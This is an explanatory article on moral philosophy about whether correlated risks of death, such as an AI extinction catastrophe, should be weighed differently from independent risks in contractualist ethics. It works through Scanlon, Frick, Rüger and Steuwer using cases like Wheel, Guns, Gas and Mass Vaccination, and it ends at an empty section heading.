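# Correlated and independent risks of death in contractualism and egalitarian ethics

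## Complaints, probabilities and three ways of spreading the same risk

The ethics of risk concerns what people may do when their choices might harm others. Most discussions are about how likely a given person is to be harmed and how bad the harm would be. But when a danger threatens many people, it may also matter whether they would be harmed separately or together. Suppose a country of fifty million people faces two dangers, each of which gives every inhabitant a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. One is a rare heart condition that strikes people separately and kills about fifty in a typical year. The other is a catastrophe that almost certainly won't happen but would kill all fifty million at once. An inhabitant who looks only at her own chances can't tell these dangers apart. Does she, or anyone else, have a stronger complaint against one than against the other?

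Some real risks of death are correlated. If artificial intelligence (AI) wiped out humanity, everyone would die together, whereas diseases and accidents mostly kill people one at a time. A government with a limited budget may have to choose which to guard against. Philosophers in two traditions have worked on this question. The language of complaints comes mainly from contractualists, who ask whether an agent can justify an act to each person it affects. Egalitarians ask how good people's lives would turn out to be, and how equal.

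### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the form of contractualism discussed here in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. Someone who acts wrongly cannot justify her act to everyone, even by pointing to the total good it produced.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains when it is reasonable to reject a principle. Suppose a principle puts a burden on one person. She has an objection to it, but if she is reasonable, she withdraws it when every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else, and the principle stands. Each comparison is between one person's reason and one other person's, without adding up burdens across people.

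Scanlon counts only personal reasons, or in his words "various individuals' reasons for objecting to that principle and alternatives to it". These need not all concern well-being. A person can object to a rule that hands out burdens by race, even if a random rule would have burdened her just as heavily, because the racist rule fails to respect her. But she has to object on her own behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another. Each of the five can object that she will drown, but not that the other four will drown too, since their deaths don't happen to her. So when a risk would kill people together, the number who would die alongside someone adds nothing, on the face of it, to what she can complain of.

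A complaint is a person's reason for objecting to an option, based on what it does to that person. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) ties complaints to well-being, so someone has a complaint against an option if she would be better off under another, and the complaint's strength depends on how much the option affects her.

Scanlon's best-known example against adding complaints together is Transmitter Room, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him "extremely painful shocks". Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will get no worse if they wait. Scanlon asks whether they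 should wait until the match ends.

Scanlon answers that they should rescue Jones now, however large the audience. If the viewers could pool their complaints, a large enough audience would justify leaving him where he is. But no viewer stands to lose more than a quarter of an hour of football. This reasoning is one way to express what John Rawls called the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has a separate life to live and that a gain to one does not make up for a loss to another. Scanlon is rejecting *aggregation* here, which means adding up the complaints of different people so that many small ones can outweigh a large one.

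A complete ban on aggregation also has awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Derek Parfit's discussion of Scanlon, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single sufferer has the strongest individual complaint, but only by one day, and it is hard to believe that this difference should decide the case. Many philosophers have therefore moved to *partial aggregation*, on which complaints may be added up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the complaint it competes with. Curran illustrates it with a choice between saving ten people from quadriplegia and saving one from death. Quadriplegia is bad enough for the ten complaints to be added together, but no number of complaints about missing part of a football match could be added up against a death. It is much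 less obvious how strong a complaint a small chance of death gives someone.

### Before the outcome and after it

So far the agent has known exactly who will suffer what, but in most real choices the agent doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who lives in a large city where people drive. He benefits all his life from his own car and from everyone else's, until a sober and careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. Allowing driving was in his interest in advance, since it brought large and nearly certain benefits at a tiny risk, but as things turned out he would have been better off if the city had banned cars. In a city that large, someone is almost certain to end up in his position. A contractualist who lets the victim object on the basis of how things turned out for him therefore seems to have to ban driving, along with nearly everything else that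 is useful and slightly dangerous.

*Ex ante contractualism* measures complaints by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. *Ex post contractualism* measures them by the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be. Scanlon's 1998 book took the ex post view. He has since moved away from it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now hold either an ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

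The labels "ex ante" and "ex post" can be understood in more than one way. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, presents the choice in the usual way, as between objections based on prospects and objections based on outcomes. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, finds this framing unhelpful because a theory of risk is supposed to guide people who do not know the outcome, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to go by outcomes. Steuwer proposes asking whose complaints the agent should consider and, in particular, how she picks those people out.

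She can use a *fixed description*, such as an ordinary name, which picks out the same person whatever happens. Or she can use an *outcome-dependent description*, such as "the person who dies", which can pick out different people depending on what happens. In a lottery that is certain to kill exactly one of a thousand people, with an equal chance for each, every participant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying under her own name. Under the description "the loser", somebody is certain to die, although nobody can yet say who. Ex ante contractualists consider people under fixed descriptions and ex post contractualists consider them under outcome-dependent ones. Curran distinguishes the two views in the same way. The advantage is that both sides can work with probabilities before anything has happened, and disagree only about which probabilities to attach to which complaints.

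### Individual risk and the pattern of deaths

A person's *individual risk* is the probability that she dies, ignoring what happens to others (statisticians call it the marginal probability). Knowing everyone's individual risk is not enough to know what may happen to the group. Suppose, for example, that two people each have a fifty per cent chance of dying, decided by coin toss.

Suppose coin tosses decide whether each of two people lives or dies. If each has her own coin, both die a quarter of the time, neither dies a quarter of the time, and exactly one dies half the time. If a single coin decides for both, either both die or neither does. If heads kills the first and tails kills the second, exactly one dies every time. In all three cases, each person has a one-half chance of dying, and the average number of deaths is one. The cases differ in *correlation*, the degree to which one person's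 death makes the deaths of others more or less likely.

Three cases in the philosophical literature are larger versions of the same thing. Otsuka (2015) devised two of them, Wheel and Guns, in *Risking life and limb*. Steuwer restates them and adds the third, Gas. In all three, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the midwestern United States, where it will kill a great many people unless the government acts. The government can avert the disaster in two ways. One releases a hazard over Florida, and Bob Johnson, a Boca Raton resident who cannot be evacuated in time, will certainly lose a leg. The other puts California's forty million people at risk, and the cases differ only in how it does so.

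In **Wheel**, a gigantic roulette wheel appears in the sky above California. It spins and releases a ball that kills exactly one person. This is a *one-victim risk*, meaning that one person is certain to die but it is uncertain who.

In **Guns**, an automated weapons system shoots down the comet, but it also has a separate gun aimed at each Californian. Each gun has its own randomizer and a one-in-40-million chance of firing, regardless of whether the others fire. This is *independent risk*, in which one person's death doesn't change the probability that another dies.

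In **Gas**, the government releases a gas that will drift to California, where there is a one-in-40-million chance that it reacts with another substance, turns toxic and kills every Californian. Otherwise, it kills none of them. This is an *all-or-none risk*, the most extreme form of positive correlation.

The wheel, the guns and the gas are all indeterministic, so there is no Californian who is already doomed but whose name the government doesn't know. Losing a leg is much less bad than dying, but much worse than running a one-in-40-million chance of dying, a risk that (as Steuwer notes) people take when they cross a road or cook with gas. So it matters a great deal whether Bob Johnson's complaint is weighed against a complaint against death or a complaint against a tiny chance of it.

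| | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | One-victim | Independent | All-or-none |
| Each Californian's individual risk | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | About 63% | 1 in 40 million |
| Average number of deaths, if anyone dies | 1 | About 1.6 | 40 million |

*Expected deaths* are the probability-weighted average number of deaths. They equal the sum of the individual risks, so forty million risks of one in forty million give one expected death. This holds whether or not the deaths are correlated, which is why that row of the table is the same for each case.

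In Guns, each gun has a probability of 1 − 1/40,000,000 of not firing. The guns are independent, so the chance that none of them fires is that number raised to the power of 40 million, which is very close to 1/*e*, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one person dies. Steuwer also gives the chance of at least two deaths as 26% and of at least three as 8%, and the chance keeps falling for higher numbers of deaths.

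The chance of at least one death, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to forty million, always equals the expected number of deaths. That total is one in all three cases, but it is spread differently over the possible first death, second death and so on. In Wheel, all of it falls on the first death. In Guns, most of it falls on the first few and almost none on the rest. In Gas, it is spread evenly, with one forty-millionth on each, because a first death never occurs without the other 39,999,999.

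### Which real dangers look like which case

An extinction-level AI catastrophe resembles Gas. It would leave no survivors, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. Curran argues more generally that if the danger of an AI catastrophe comes true for one person, it is likely to come true for many, and the outcome is "binary, or at least close to it". The resemblance is in the pattern of risk, not its size. One in forty million is just the figure that brings expected deaths in California to one, and anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is far more probable can raise the number and keep the case. Some other ways AI could kill are much closer to Guns, such as a faulty diagnostic program that occasionally misses a tumour.

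Most disease risks are also roughly independent, since one person's stroke or cancer barely changes her neighbour's chances. Independence also makes the death toll easy to predict when the risks are of a more ordinary size. If each gun had a one in 10,000 chance of firing, the expected toll would be 4,000, and the actual toll would fall between about 3,875 and 4,125 nineteen times out of twenty. If the risk in Gas were one in 10,000, the expected toll would again be 4,000, but no possible outcome would have a toll near that. Contagious diseases are not independent, because one person's infection makes other people's more likely. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, lists preparation for an unlikely pandemic and civil defence against nuclear war among the real decisions in which a small probability of harm to very many people competes with a larger probability of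 harm to a few.

Outside the contractualist debate, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) draw a closely related distinction in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*. They call lives "predictable" when we can estimate fairly accurately how many will be lost because of a decision, and "unpredictable" when the decision will most likely cause no deaths but has a small chance of causing some. They think people usually take more care to protect predictable lives, partly because small probabilities are hard to estimate and easy to underestimate, and they see no ethical reason for the difference. They also observe that deaths that are unpredictable for one agent may be predictable for a whole society. A single laboratory may never have a fatal accident, but a country with thousands of laboratories can expect a few. Extinction doesn't become predictable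 in this way, because it can happen at most once.

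## Ex ante contractualism: each person's own risk

Some contractualists measure complaints in a way that commits them to saying that no one's complaint depends on whether deaths would come separately or all at once. They are committed to this even if they have never thought about correlation.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, comes to ex ante contractualism through public policy, where he sees a dilemma. If people may object to whatever actually happens to them, most public policy runs into the same trouble as driving. If they may object only to what they could expect beforehand, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis, which simply adds everything up. James takes the second option and argues that a difference remains. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the version that later critics have mostly discussed. The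 reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A person can object to an option only because of what it does to her.
2. The agent has to choose before she knows the outcome. At that point, what an option does to a person is give her a prospect, meaning a range of ways her life might go, with a probability for each.
3. So a person's complaint against a possible harm is the complaint she would have against suffering it for certain, discounted by how unlikely she is to suffer it.
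4. The agent compares the discounted complaints one at a time and chooses the option against which the strongest complaint is weakest.

Ex post contractualists can accept the first step and, in outline, the fourth. They reject the move from the second to the third.

The probabilities depend on what the agent knows. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) takes Frick to mean uncertainty about the facts, whether or not the world is indeterministic. For James, too, the agent's information matters. The risk that a driver kills someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for her to take into account, but a regulator who knows about thousands of such trips may have to act on that risk.

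Now suppose that Ann is one of two people at risk, that *h* is the strength of her complaint against certain death, and that *p* is her chance of dying. Her complaint is then *p* × *h*. Her chance of dying is the chance that both of them die plus the chance that she alone dies. Correlation only moves probability from one of these to the other. If each person has her own coin, Ann's chance is a quarter plus a quarter. If one coin decides for both, it is a half plus zero, and if the coin always kills exactly one of them, it is zero plus a half. Her complaint is ½*h* every time. (This assumes that death is equally bad for Ann whether or not the other person dies too.)

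The same goes for larger groups. Each Californian's complaint is equally strong in Wheel, Guns and Gas, and Bob Johnson's complaint about his leg outweighs it in all three cases. If a rare heart condition and a catastrophe each give someone a one-in-a-million chance of dying, her complaints about the two risks are equally strong.

### Mass Vaccination

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination, which Suikkanen and Rüger both restate. A virus will kill one million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is only enough capacity to produce one kind. Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs, and they will all walk on crutches for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine fails. The failures are independent, and the expected number of deaths is 1,000.

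Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg, and 0 to death. Vaccine 1 gives each child 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99 on average. Vaccine 2 would have the higher expected value for each child until its chance of failure reached 20%. So ex ante contractualists choose Vaccine 2, even though some children will almost certainly die who would have lived with Vaccine 1.

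Frick defends this by starting with a single child, Clara. If she were the only patient, a doctor who cared only about her would give her Vaccine 2. If there is a second child with the same prospects, Vaccine 2 is best for him too, and giving it to him takes nothing away from Clara. The same is true of every further child, up to the millionth. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each child that they did what was in her best interest, which they couldn't say if they had chosen Vaccine 1. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues similarly that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that a dealing with a group may be made up of many such dealings with individuals.

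Frick thinks the argument establishes ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being. Rüger calls the argument "very seductive" but thinks contractualists should reject both it and the principle. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also fails to secure compensation for victims.

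Frick also uses Clara against the ex post view. If she takes Vaccine 2 on her own and dies, Frick thinks she has no complaint about the choice. Ex post contractualists say that a child who dies in the mass programme does have a complaint, because it was certain that somebody would die. Frick questions why that certainty should help her case, since if she had been lucky, someone else would have died instead. According to Suikkanen, Frick thinks that appealing to this certainty amounts to adding up complaints across different possible worlds.

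**Shared Batch**, a constructed variant that is not Frick's, changes one detail of the case. All the doses of Vaccine 2 come from one batch, which has a 0.1% chance of being faulty. The vaccine fails for every child if the batch is faulty and works for every child otherwise.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2, independent failures | Vaccine 2, Shared Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's risk of death | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
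| Each child's expected well-being | 8 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that no child dies | 100% | Practically zero | 99.9% |
| Number of deaths | 0 | Usually between about 940 and 1,060 | 0 or 1,000,000 |

Ex ante contractualism still favors Vaccine 2 by the same margin, because Clara's own risk does not depend on whether other children's doses came from the same batch as hers.

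The argument from one child to a million seems to work here too. Steuwer accepts it for independent risks with no already determined victims, because nothing connects such risks and so there is no reason not to impose them all at once. The risks in Shared Batch are connected, but no child survives because another dies. If each child would take the gamble alone, it is hard to see which of them could object, on her own behalf, to everyone taking it together. Frick's opponents also can't say that somebody was certain to die, because most likely nobody will.

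### Rüger's hostages

Frick also considers Vaccine 3, which is sure to save 999,000 children unharmed and fail for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already identify by their genes. Ex ante contractualists prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3 because, on Rüger's numbers, a doomed child loses 8 if the doctors choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, whereas any other child loses only 2 if the doctors choose Vaccine 1 instead. Frick thinks it matters that with Vaccine 2 "we know that someone will die", while with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die".

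Rüger's objection begins with a small change to Vaccine 3. The doctors have tested every child and found exactly 1,000 with the fatal gene, but then the computer system breaks down and they can't recover the names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1% chance of having the gene, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine that it prohibited when the doctors had the names. Rüger finds this hard to accept, because the same children are doomed in both cases.

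He then describes a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes, twenty-five made of extra-heavy glass and the last of ordinary glass. You must tell the villain either to shoot at the last box, which kills the person inside, or to shoot at the other twenty-five, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the people inside, leaving them at 9.5 instead of 10. If you refuse to choose, everyone dies. When you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save her, because no disfigured hostage has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

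If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the last box. Shooting at that box gives each of them an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. So on the ex ante view, one should kill the person in the last box.

With *n* people behind heavy glass, each hostage has one chance in *n* + 1 of losing 10 if you choose the last box, and *n* chances in *n* + 1 of losing 0.5 if you choose the others. Choosing the last box is better for everyone in prospect when 0.5 × *n* is greater than 10, that is, when more than twenty people are behind heavy glass. A utilitarian who added up the injuries would get the same threshold, even though adding another box doesn't make anyone's death or disfigurement worse.

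Frick calls this kind of result "counting the numbers without aggregating". The number of people changes each hostage's prospects, and each hostage's complaint is about her own prospects. Rüger replies that contractualists ought to worry about a theory that supports sacrificing one person's life to protect many others from a fairly minor injury, whatever the justification.

Steuwer offers a solution that keeps part of the ex ante view. "The person in the last box" is a fixed description, because it picks out the same hostage whatever you choose. On Steuwer's version, that hostage can object to certain death even though nobody knows her name, and so can each of the children with the fatal gene. The drawback is that a great deal then depends on whether a victim is already determined or will be determined by chance. Frick and Rüger think this difference doesn't matter morally.

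Rüger's cases make trouble for the ex ante view because some people's safety is correlated with other people's deaths. There is only one ordinary box, so if one hostage is in it, the others are not. Suppose instead that the villain will either disfigure every hostage or spin a wheel that has a 1/26 chance of blowing them all up and otherwise leaves them unharmed. The wheel gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62 and disfigurement gives her 9.5, so the ex ante view picks the wheel, whether there are two hostages or two million. This choice doesn't sacrifice one hostage to spare the others disfigurement, though one may still think it too reckless.

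Steuwer's amendment makes no difference to Shared Batch either, even if the batch is already faulty or sound and the doctors don't know which. No fixed description picks out a child who is more likely to die than the others. The doctors are uncertain about the batch, and knowing more about who is who wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

### Plans that unfold in stages

In his 1998 book, Scanlon rejected the ex ante view for a different reason. Some rules are in everyone's interest when people adopt them but later impose terrible burdens on a few. Suikkanen discusses the example of a rule that subjects a tiny minority, selected at random, to painful and dangerous medical experiments without their consent.

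Suppose the experiments kill one person in 100,000 and the resulting medicine lowers everyone else's risk of dying from disease by one in 1,000. Before the draw, the rule reduces each person's overall risk of death by about 99 in 100,000, so it seems nobody could object to it on the basis of her prospects. But most people, and certainly most contractualists, think forcing someone into a fatal experiment is wrong.

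Frick responds with the *decomposition test*. As Suikkanen states it, a principle governing a multi-stage activity is acceptable only if the voluntary actions at every stage are justifiable to each person at the time. Steuwer describes it as a requirement that each action be justifiable to each person. The draw may pass this test, but the experiment fails because by then one person faces death and everyone else stands to lose only a small reduction in risk. Vaccine 2 passes because, after giving the children the vaccine, the doctors do nothing further to the unlucky ones.

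James describes an execution lottery that shows how little the test depends on the overall odds. The first draw decides whether anyone will be executed, and the second would decide whom. The first is so heavily weighted against an execution that the second has never taken place. Each citizen's risk is tiny, and probably nobody will ever be executed. But if the second draw did take place, the executioner would still have to justify killing a particular person.

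Steuwer applies the decomposition test to a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for its truth. Bomber crews at an air base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the planes would carry more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half would not have to fly. Before the selection, this plan would have doubled everyone's chance of survival, but the base rejected it. The plan fails the test because, after the selection, the commanders would be sending particular pilots to certain death.

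In another version of the story, all the pilots take off and neither they nor the commanders know which planes are carrying bombs. Steuwer finds this just as objectionable, but thinks that Frick's version of the view may allow it, since each pilot's risk of death, as far as anyone knows, falls from 75% to 50%. If so, agents could pass the test by not finding out whom they are about to kill. Frick has a partial answer, because he excuses ignorance only where there are justifiable limits on the resources the agent can use to find out, and the commanders could presumably look inside the planes. This answer wouldn't help where the information can't be obtained, as with Rüger's lost list.

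The decomposition test is also in tension with the argument about Clara. That argument, like Hare's, divides a large decision by person, and the whole is acceptable if each person gets a good deal. The test divides the decision by time instead. The two divisions give opposite answers about the experiments, because every person gets a good deal at the start but one of them has a decisive complaint at the end. A defender of Frick therefore needs a reason to give priority to the later stage. Perhaps the reason is that whoever carries out the experiment must be able to justify it to the person experimented on, who by then has nothing to gain.

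James suggests a different way to deal with forced experiments. He imagines a case in which only a compulsory lottery would produce medical advances that save millions. The issue then, he thinks, is how much each person's interest in controlling her own body weighs against saving lives, rather than how likely she is to be harmed. He allows that this interest might make the other considerations irrelevant. On this approach, the experiments could be wrong even if the rule were in everyone's interest at the start, and reaching that conclusion would not require a test that looks at stages.

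### When everyone gets the same news

In both the experiments and the bombing plan, there is a point when luck has divided people into winners and losers but the agent has not yet harmed the losers. This can't happen in the same way in Shared Batch, because no laboratory result could show that the batch will fail for Clara and work for her brother.

Suppose the doctors get a warning before they start vaccinating, and the probability that the batch is faulty rises from 0.1% to 30%. Vaccine 2 is now worth 7 to each child and Vaccine 1 is still worth 8, so every child has a complaint against using Vaccine 2. If the news is good, every child's complaint against Vaccine 1 gets slightly stronger. Either way, the news affects every child's prospects in the same way. If a plan is best for one child in advance, given what the doctors may learn, then following it is also best for her at each later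 stage. Since all the children are in her position, a plan that was best for everyone at the start never fails the decomposition test.

However, this depends on the children having the same potential gains as well as the same risk. Suppose one child in ten is naturally resistant to the paralysis, so that Vaccine 1 would leave her unharmed and Vaccine 2 would offer her only a risk of death. At 0.1%, that risk lowers her expected well-being by 0.01, while each of the other children would be 1.99 worse off in expectation with Vaccine 1 than with Vaccine 2, so the ex ante view still favors Vaccine 2. But if a warning raises the risk to 15%, each resistant child would be 1.5 worse off in expectation with Vaccine 2, and each of the others would be only 0.5 worse off with Vaccine 1. The ex ante view then favors Vaccine 1, although nine children in ten would still have better prospects with Vaccine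 2.

So people who would all die together can still have complaints against one another. In this example, the conflict comes from the unequal benefits, and it would be just as strong if the news had raised each child's separate risk to 15%. A shared fate rules out conflicts that arise only because some people turn out to be victims and others do not.

### What the view leaves out

Many people will feel that Shared Batch and the original case differ morally, though they may disagree about which is worse. Some will be horrified by any plan that could kill all one million children, while others will prefer such a plan to one that is practically certain to kill some. Ex ante contractualists can't support either reaction by pointing to a child's complaint, because every child has the same complaint in both cases.

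Ex ante contractualists could look for support outside contractualism, as Frick already does for another reason. In his case Miners, Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other miners, which would save two lives on average. Jones has by far the strongest individual complaint, so the ex ante view saves him. Here the view clearly differs from cost-benefit analysis. But with a thousand other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that at some such number his view "goes too far". He therefore adds a non-contractualist principle that considers how an action affects people's well-being overall.

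Rüger thinks this is ad hoc. If Frick may call in another principle whenever his theory gives the wrong answer, ex post contractualists may do so too. They could accept Vaccine 2, for example, on the grounds that a million paralysed legs are a greater total loss than a thousand deaths. (On Rüger's scale, the totals are 2,000,000 and 10,000.)

Even if Frick is entitled to the extra principle, it may not distinguish correlated from independent risks. Suppose the thousand miners face a single collapse that would kill them all, instead of separate accidents, and the safety work reduces its probability from 3% to 1%. The work still saves twenty lives on average. If the principle is based only on expected well-being, it gives weight to the number of miners but not to whether they would die together. To treat the collapse differently, Frick would need a principle that also depends on how the deaths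 are spread over the possible outcomes, and no miner could complain about that spread on the basis of her own prospects.

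## Ex post contractualism when nobody is certain to be harmed

Ex post contractualists think an agent must justify her action to whoever ends up harmed, even if nobody can say beforehand who that will be. They disagree about when she may anticipate the victim's complaint and how much weight to give it.

Sophia Reibetanz gave an early answer in 1998, using a case called Unexploded Mine, which Suikkanen retells. Just after a war, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that has a mine somewhere in it. The mine is certain to injure exactly one of them, because they work far apart. You have a device for removing mines safely, and nobody else nearby knows how to use it. But you are weak and the weather is bad, so you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

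If each labourer discounts her complaint by her own 1% risk, it is only a tenth as strong as yours, so ex ante contractualists say you may stay in bed. (With nine labourers they would say you must go, although the mine would injure one person either way.) Reibetanz thinks you should go, because you know that one labourer will be injured if you don't, and it makes no moral difference which one. That labourer's complaint therefore counts in full and is ten times as strong as yours.

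### The coin that might land on its edge

Reibetanz reasons this way only when somebody is certain to suffer the harm. If there is a chance that nobody will, each person must again discount her complaint by her own risk. In Wheel, exactly one Californian dies, so the victim has a full complaint against death, which outweighs Bob Johnson's complaint about his leg. In Guns, there is a 37% chance that no gun fires, so each Californian's complaint is only one forty-millionth as strong. Bob's complaint outweighs it, and he keeps his leg.

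Steuwer objects with the example of a coin toss. Heads benefits A and harms B, and tails does the reverse. One of them is certain to lose, so on Reibetanz's version the loser's complaint counts in full, which may rule out the toss even if both A and B would do well to accept it. Now suppose the coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on its edge, in which case nobody is harmed. Harm is no longer certain, so A and B can each complain only of a risk of just under a half, and the toss may become permissible. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility could make the toss permissible. The effect would be far larger in Wheel, where a one-in-a-million chance that the wheel releases no ball would reduce the strongest complaint from a full complaint against death to about one forty-millionth of that.

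Mass Vaccination has the same problem. Vaccine 2 could work for all one million children, although the probability of this is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Rüger calls it statistically certain that at least one child will die, and thinks this is enough for ex post contractualists to reject the vaccine. But Reibetanz's restriction, read literally, would let them accept it.

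Reibetanz could treat near-certainty as certainty, but then she would need a cut-off. With a cut-off of 99%, a complaint would count in full at a probability of 99% but for almost nothing at 98.9%.

### The chance that someone dies

Otsuka removes the jump by proposing that we discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* suffers the harm, instead of the chance that a particular person does. When the coin might land on its edge, the loser's complaint is 0.999999 times as strong as before, and the edge should make about that small a difference. In Guns, the complaint against death keeps 63% of its strength.

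Whether this protects the Californians depends on how bad Bob's loss is. Suppose losing a leg costs him a fifth of what death costs a Californian. The complaint against Guns then outweighs his as long as the chance of at least one death is above 20%, so at 63% the government should release the hazard over Florida. If each gun were only a tenth as likely to fire, the chance of any death would be about 9.5%, and the government should spare Bob's leg instead. The verdict changes because the danger is much smaller, which is a better reason than that a death is no longer certain.

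Otsuka's main idea is that the case for preventing the greater harm is hardly weaker when we don't know who the victim would be. He extends this to indeterministic risks. If the government never spins the wheel, there may be no fact about which Californian would have died, but Otsuka doesn't think this gives the government a reason to spin it.

The proposal is ambiguous, however, because Otsuka also says, in a sentence that Francis quotes, that what matters in his cases is "simply the expected number who would suffer" the harm. The ambiguity makes no difference in Wheel, where the chance that someone dies and the expected number of deaths are both one. In Guns, the chance is 0.63 but the expected number is still one, because more than one gun can fire.

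### Ranking people from worst off to best off

Steuwer, who is not himself an ex post contractualist, works out a version that keeps track of these further deaths. In each possible outcome, it ranks everybody by the strength of their complaints, strongest first, with some further rule to break ties so that no two people share a place. "The worst-off Californian" then means whoever is in first place, who can be a different person in each outcome. The same goes for "the second worst-off Californian" and so on down to the forty-millionth.

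On Steuwer's principle, which he calls *Ex Post Discounting*, each of these people has a complaint discounted by the chance that whoever occupies her place suffers harm. When death is the only harm in question, the people who die fill the top places. So the person in place *k* dies if, and only if, at least *k* people die. If *h* is the strength of a complaint against certain death and *N* is the number of deaths, then:

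complaint of the *k*-th worst off = *h* × P(*N* ≥ *k*)

These probabilities add up to the expected number of deaths. If three people die, for example, the statements "at least one person dies", "at least two people die" and "at least three people die" are true, and the same statement with any higher number is false. The number of true statements equals the number of deaths in every outcome, so the expected numbers are equal too. The expected number of true statements is P(*N* ≥ 1) + P(*N* ≥ 2) + …, the sum of the statements' probabilities.

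In Wheel, exactly one person dies, so that person, the worst off, has a full complaint and nobody else has any. In Guns, the chance of exactly *k* deaths is very close to 1/*e* divided by *k* factorial, which gives 37% for no deaths, 37% for one, 18% for two and 6% for three. Subtracting these from 100% in turn gives the chance of at least one death, at least two, and so on.

| Place in the ranking | Wheel | Guns |
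|---|---|---|
| Worst off | 1 | 0.63 |
| Second worst off | 0 | 0.26 |
| Third worst off | 0 | 0.08 |
| Fourth worst off | 0 | 0.02 |
| Everyone else together | 0 | Less than 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are fractions of *h*. A named Californian has the same complaint in both columns, one forty-millionth of *h*, so any difference between Wheel and Guns has to come from the ranking. Correlation can matter to an ex post contractualist because it shifts strength of complaint between the top of the ranking and lower places, even though the total stays the same when everyone's individual risk is fixed.

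### Does a second death count for less?

It isn't obvious what to do with a list of complaints like this. Victor Tadros, whose argument Steuwer discusses, thinks harm is especially hard to justify when it is certain to happen. His example amounts to a choice between flipping one coin, which always kills exactly one of two people, and flipping a separate coin for each person, which has a 75% chance of killing at least one and a 25% chance of killing both.

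Tadros prefers the separate risks, though one might call the options a tie because the chance that nobody dies makes up for the chance that both do. He thinks we have a special reason to avoid a situation in which somebody will definitely be harmed. He argues that the loss of two lives is not twice as hard to justify as the loss of one, since the two people are separate and nobody suffers a double loss.

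Steuwer thinks that the separateness of persons supports the opposite conclusion. A death is just as bad for the person who dies when someone else dies too. If the agent gives the second death less weight, one victim's loss counts for less because of another person's death, which does not seem to respect her as a separate individual. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should want to treat options alike when they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are spread across outcomes. Wheel and Guns would then be equally hard to justify.

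Steuwer seems right that the second death is no less bad, but a contractualist could accept this and still side with Tadros. In the ranking, the option with a certain death has complaints of 1 and 0, and the option with separate risks has complaints of 0.75 and 0.25. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time will compare the strongest on each side, and 0.75 is less than 1. The options tie only if she adds the 0.25 to the 0.75.

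Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends an ex post rule that permits choosing one prospect over another if the expected strongest complaint against the other is at least as strong. In Bob Johnson and Guns, this means finding the strongest complaint in each outcome and averaging these complaints, weighted by probability. The strongest complaint is *h* whether one gun fires or five do, so the average is 0.63*h*, and deaths after the first make no difference. A hazard with a 63% chance of killing one person would therefore count the same as Guns against Bob's leg, although its expected number of deaths is only 0.63.

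Someone who believes in partial aggregation can add some of the lower complaints, since a quarter of a complaint against death is presumably relevant to a whole one. But the totals won't always tie exactly. If a complaint had to be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor to be relevant, only the first two places in Guns would count against the victim in Wheel. Together they amount to about 0.90 of a complaint against death, so Guns would be slightly easier to justify. The shortfall is small because nearly all the strength in Guns is near the top of the ranking. This isn't true of Gas, where a single chance event decides whether all forty million Californians die.

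### Whose complaint is it?

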